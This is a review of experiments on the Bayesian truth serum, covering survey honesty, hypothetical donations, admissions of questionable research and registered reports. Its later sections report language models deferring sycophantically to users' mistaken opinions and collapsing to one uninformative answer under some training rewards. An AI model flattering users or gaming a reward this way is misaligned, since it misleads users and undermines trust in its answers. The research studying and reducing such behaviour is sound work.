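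A third experiment left out the promise. Its 27 participants read only that their pay would depend on their own responses and those of earlier respondents. They made no predictions, and each answer paid its final value in the second experiment's truth-serum group. Overall, they claimed to recognise 19 percent of the invented items, compared with 13 percent in the truth-serum group and 24 percent in its comparison group. Their false claims became less frequent as they went along, and on the last quarter of the items they made fewer than either group, although only the difference from the comparison group was statistically significant.

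Lehmann treats these learning effects as the only experimental evidence about the truth serum itself, as opposed to the promise. They show that people can learn to be honest from payments that reward it, but they are little evidence of whether honesty survives as an equilibrium. The payments in the third experiment were fixed in advance, so the participants weren't playing a game with each other and couldn't drift into a dishonest equilibrium. Weaver and Prelec also compared these participants with people from an earlier experiment, without randomly assigning people to the two groups.

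Frank and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on a much larger scale, in online experiments with coin flips and dice rolls. One group received the promise, another received the promise and a running report of its scores, and a third received neither. According to Lehmann, the promise reduced exaggeration, while the feedback added little.

A fair coin is an odd test of the truth serum because everyone knows the frequencies in advance, so the score gives nobody a reason to report her flip truthfully. Any gain in honesty must have come from what people believed about the score. The experiment does have the advantage that researchers know roughly how many heads to expect.

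The second experiment also gives some evidence about small groups. Weaver and Prelec calculated each payment from the answers collected so far, starting with those of ten volunteers. In theory, a dishonest answer can score higher than an honest one in a group this small, but even with so few answers, claims to recognise invented items scored lower on average than denials.

### Donations that nobody has to make

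People tend to be more generous when they say what they would give to a good cause than when they have to pay. Researchers can therefore also check answers by comparing hypothetical votes with real ones.

Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on whether the whole group should donate to a public good. In Lehmann's figures, averaged over two causes, 40 percent voted in favour when the donation was real and 81 percent when it was hypothetical. The truth serum's promise lowered the hypothetical figure to 66 percent, removing a little over a third of the gap. Warning people that hypothetical votes tend to be too generous had about the same effect. The promise worked only for women and for people with little experience of such studies.

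Weaver and Prelec reported a larger effect when they asked 114 people to vote on donating $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts. The share in favour was 44 percent when the vote was real, 76 percent when it was hypothetical and 47 percent when it was hypothetical with the truth serum. In a fourth group, which had practised with the truth serum beforehand, 50 percent were in favour. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so a remaining bias of 20 points could easily have gone undetected.

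The prediction task could explain part of this result, because only the truth-serum groups had to predict the vote. Estimating how many others would really pay may be enough to make people reconsider their own answers. The score is a less likely explanation, since people didn't see it before voting and it favoured the generous answer, "yes". In the truth-serum group without practice, the information scores were +0.35 for "yes" and −0.10 for "no".

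### Admitting to questionable research

The best-known application of the truth serum is a survey published in 2012, which had no answer key. Prelec and two colleagues emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities to ask whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, such as leaving out studies that "didn't work", and received 2,155 responses. Because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't pay individuals, so they offered to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. The truth-serum group was told that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful they were, and received a link to Prelec's 2004 paper. The comparison group was told only that there would be a donation.

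In the comparison group, 0.6 percent of researchers admitted falsifying data, compared with 1.7 percent in the truth-serum group. Admissions of stopping data collection early, after getting the desired result, were also higher in the truth-serum group (22.5 percent versus 15.6 percent), as were admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction (35 percent versus 27 percent). Only the last two differences were statistically significant after a correction for ten comparisons. Admission rates were almost the same for several other practices, including the most common, failing to report everything the researcher had measured, which 63.4 percent of the comparison group and 66.5 percent of the truth-serum group admitted.

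Both groups estimated how common each practice was, so the prediction task is again unlikely to explain the difference between them. The researchers said that they couldn't separate the effect of asking for honesty from the effect of rewarding it. They also had to assume that a higher admission rate meant more honest answers. That assumption is reasonable for falsifying data, since few people would falsely confess to it, but less certain for practices that many psychologists considered defensible.

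### Two registered reports

Two registered reports have tested the truth serum, and neither found the expected benefit. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before the researchers collect the data, so they can't choose their hypothesis or analysis to fit the results.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, set out to repeat an earlier experiment in which the truth serum had changed answers to four of seven questions. They recruited 706 people in Britain in 2022 and asked them to rate their agreement with seven statements, on subjects such as torture, free will and modesty, on a seven-point scale. They designed the groups to separate the parts of the treatment:

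| Group | When people made predictions | Possible bonus | What they read about the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | After all seven answers | None | Nothing |
| Extra money | After all seven answers | £1 for the top third | It would reward the quality of their answers |
| Prediction | With each answer | None | Nothing |
| Truth serum | With each answer | £1 for the top third | It would reward truthfulness |

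The truth-serum group did not differ significantly from the control group on any of the seven questions. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a conventionally small effect, but not a smaller one.

Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak signs that people answered differently when they also made predictions. The prediction group differed from the control group on one question and from the truth-serum group on another. These differences may be due to the test used, which treated one group's answers as the exact distribution to expect. This ignores chance variation in that group and so makes differences look more significant than they are. When they ran a test that allows for chance in both groups, they found no significant difference between any two groups.

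People have little obvious reason to lie about determinism to a stranger on the internet. If the control group was already answering honestly, a working truth serum would have changed nothing. The result is therefore better evidence that researchers don't need the truth serum for questions like these than that it fails when people want to lie. In a 2022 experiment by Baillon and others, which Lehmann describes, the truth serum also made no difference to what people reported about their health, well-being and language skills. When the questionnaire had one answer already selected, people in the truth-serum group were slightly less likely to keep it, perhaps because they were paying more attention.

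In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) used statements that people might be embarrassed to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Among 877 people recruited from six English-speaking countries, the truth serum reduced agreement with these statements, although the researchers had expected an increase. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more agreement, the comparison group averaged 25.0 and the truth-serum group 23.1. A third group, which received its first bonuses halfway through to build trust in the scheme, averaged 22.9.

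Making predictions doesn't explain the difference, because all three groups did it. But only the truth-serum groups could earn a bonus and read that an algorithm would judge how truthfully they answered. Neville and Williams suggest that people who expected to be judged may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also say they may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. One statement was that younger people are usually more productive at work than older people. In a young sample, agreeing may be the conventional response, and someone who thinks harder about it may agree less. Without an answer key, the experiment can't show which group was more honest.

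Before Neville and Williams published their results, Lehmann had concluded that the promise reliably makes answers more accurate. The evidence for this is good when people have a clear motive to exaggerate and a researcher can check their answers. The two registered reports leave little support for it when the questions are about attitudes.

### Did anyone understand the rule?

None of these experiments explained the scoring formula to respondents. Neville and Williams asked the truth-serum groups what percentage of people would earn a bonus, but not how an answer earned its score. In the ordinary version, 96 percent chose the correct percentage, as did 76 percent in the version with early payments. None of the experiments provides evidence that respondents worked out that their true answer was likely to be surprisingly common, which is the reasoning the theory attributes to them.

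The promise wasn't always accurate. In Frank and colleagues' study and both registered reports, the highest-ranked respondents earned a bonus, and a bonus based on rank can reward a lie even when honesty has the highest expected score. Respondents who trusted the promise could not have noticed this.

Explaining the rule might not have helped. *Belief Elicitation* tested a different scoring rule, which pays in chances to win a prize. Participants knew the correct probability and only had to report it. When they received clear information about the incentives, more than 40 percent of their reports were wrong, and only 15 percent of participants told the truth consistently. This is why an unexplained promise can do better than an explained rule. According to Lehmann, it did better than a proper scoring rule in a 2011 experiment by Shaw and colleagues, in which people judged the quality of online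 content.

### When people can see what pays

Gao and colleagues (2014) tested how people behave when they do understand their payments. They recruited people online to play a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. Each player saw one of two signals, reported one of two answers, and was shown the payment for each of the four possible outcomes. As Lehmann recounts, the players soon coordinated on uninformative equilibria that paid more than honesty. A comparison group paid a flat fee was more honest.

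This is a warning about peer prediction, but it applies less directly to the truth serum, under which a unanimous group has information scores of zero. A survey respondent also answers a question once, doesn't see a table of payments, and usually can't learn what the others are doing. The players in the experiment played repeatedly, saw the payments, and could learn what the others were doing. Reporting a signal they had just seen also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

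The result bears more closely on the small-group versions of the truth serum, in which people earn more by all giving the same answer than by answering honestly. It also suggests that proving honesty is an equilibrium is not enough to ensure honest answers when people play repeatedly and can see a more profitable alternative. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with the truth serum, showing people their payments over many rounds, although this would most directly test whether groups stay honest.

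### Training a language model not to defer

Language models often agree with a user's mistaken opinion even when they would otherwise have answered correctly. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to reduce it without telling the model which answers were correct. The training works as follows:

1. The model receives a true-or-false question together with a user's opinion about the answer.
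2. It generates 64 separate responses. Each contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true".
3. A program scores every response by the truth serum at α = 1, treating the 64 responses as a group of respondents.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

In the main experiment, Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, on 800 questions. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model 100 new questions, each with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed 23 percent of the model's answers before training and 4 percent after. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80 to 93 percent, while accuracy without it fell by two points.

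They then repeated the training with other rewards. The table gives the change in percentage points when the model answers the test questions without making a prediction.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Known correct answers | −18 | +17 |
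| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum with a fixed budget | 0 | −5 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |

The truth serum did about as well as a reward based on the correct answers, but a simpler method, training the model directly on correct answers, reduced the changed answers to 1 percent with about an eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore mainly of interest when correct answers are scarce. It encourages a model to report its existing beliefs, so training may reinforce any that are wrong.

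Mytsyk and colleagues ran each setting only once, and with 100 test questions a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. Of the four other small models they trained, only Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on the true-or-false questions, and only when it also had to make predictions. The other three hardly changed, although one of them had little room to improve. On a separate test in which a simulated user keeps pushing back, all five models held their position longer on average, three of them significantly longer.

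### How training can collapse

When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the information score, SmolLM3 ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question. This reward does nothing to keep the predictions accurate, so an answer can look surprisingly common just because the predictions for it are too low. When the model also had to make predictions, its accuracy fell by 25 points under this reward. The user's opinion also changed 24 points fewer answers than before, but that doesn't show an improvement, because a model that always answers "true" does so whatever the user's opinion is.

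Phi-3 collapsed in the same way under the full truth-serum reward, so Mytsyk and colleagues used the correct answers to choose, by hand, an earlier version of the model that still worked. They did this in no other run, but without the correct answers they might not have noticed that the training had failed.

The theory partly explains these collapses. When all 64 responses agree and predict unanimity, they all score zero, which gives training no signal because it relies on differences between scores. A dissenting answer would not be penalised, but this has no effect on training once the model has stopped producing such answers. Moving towards unanimity can even raise scores, because when the answers converge before the predictions do, the popular answer is more common than predicted.

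### What equilibrium theory explains

The success of the prediction score on its own is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. One is that the instructions told the model it would earn more for an answer that was more common than expected, which may have made it less likely to simply agree with the user. The other is that responses that gave the majority answer may also have made better predictions, so rewarding the predictions indirectly rewarded that answer.

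The robust truth serum has the stronger theoretical guarantee for a group of 64, since it makes honesty a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more. But in training it made sycophancy worse, while the Peer Truth Serum, whose guarantee depends on further conditions, reduced it. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show what happens to a model that already defers to users sometimes and that training changes in small steps. Mytsyk and colleagues' proof that honest answers score higher in large groups doesn't show that training will make the model more honest either.

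The results about which equilibrium scores highest matter even less here, because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. A reward that gives the whole group a higher score for honesty therefore gives the model no additional push towards it. This may be why the weight on the prediction score, α, made little difference. The model's changed answers fell by 21 points with α at 2, where honesty is the lowest-scoring equilibrium for a group of people, and by 14 points with α at one half, where it is the highest-scoring.

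The model's predictions also differ from those in the theory. Mytsyk and colleagues asked the model what percentage of *people* would say "true", then scored the prediction against its own 64 answers. They consider the human percentage a workable substitute but didn't check how closely the two agree.

Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the mechanisms performed differently because the truth serum and the Peer Truth Serum pay more for rarer answers, whereas the robust version does not. They also note that the robust score may have failed because it is noisier, since it compares each response with only two others instead of all 64. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Peer Truth Serum also pays a response according to whether it matches a single peer. Another possibility is that the model only needed a reward for giving its own majority answer, since it was already right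 80 percent of the time under pressure. Testing a reward for agreeing with the majority of the 64 responses would show whether the truth serum's comparison with predictions is necessary, but Mytsyk and colleagues didn't do this.
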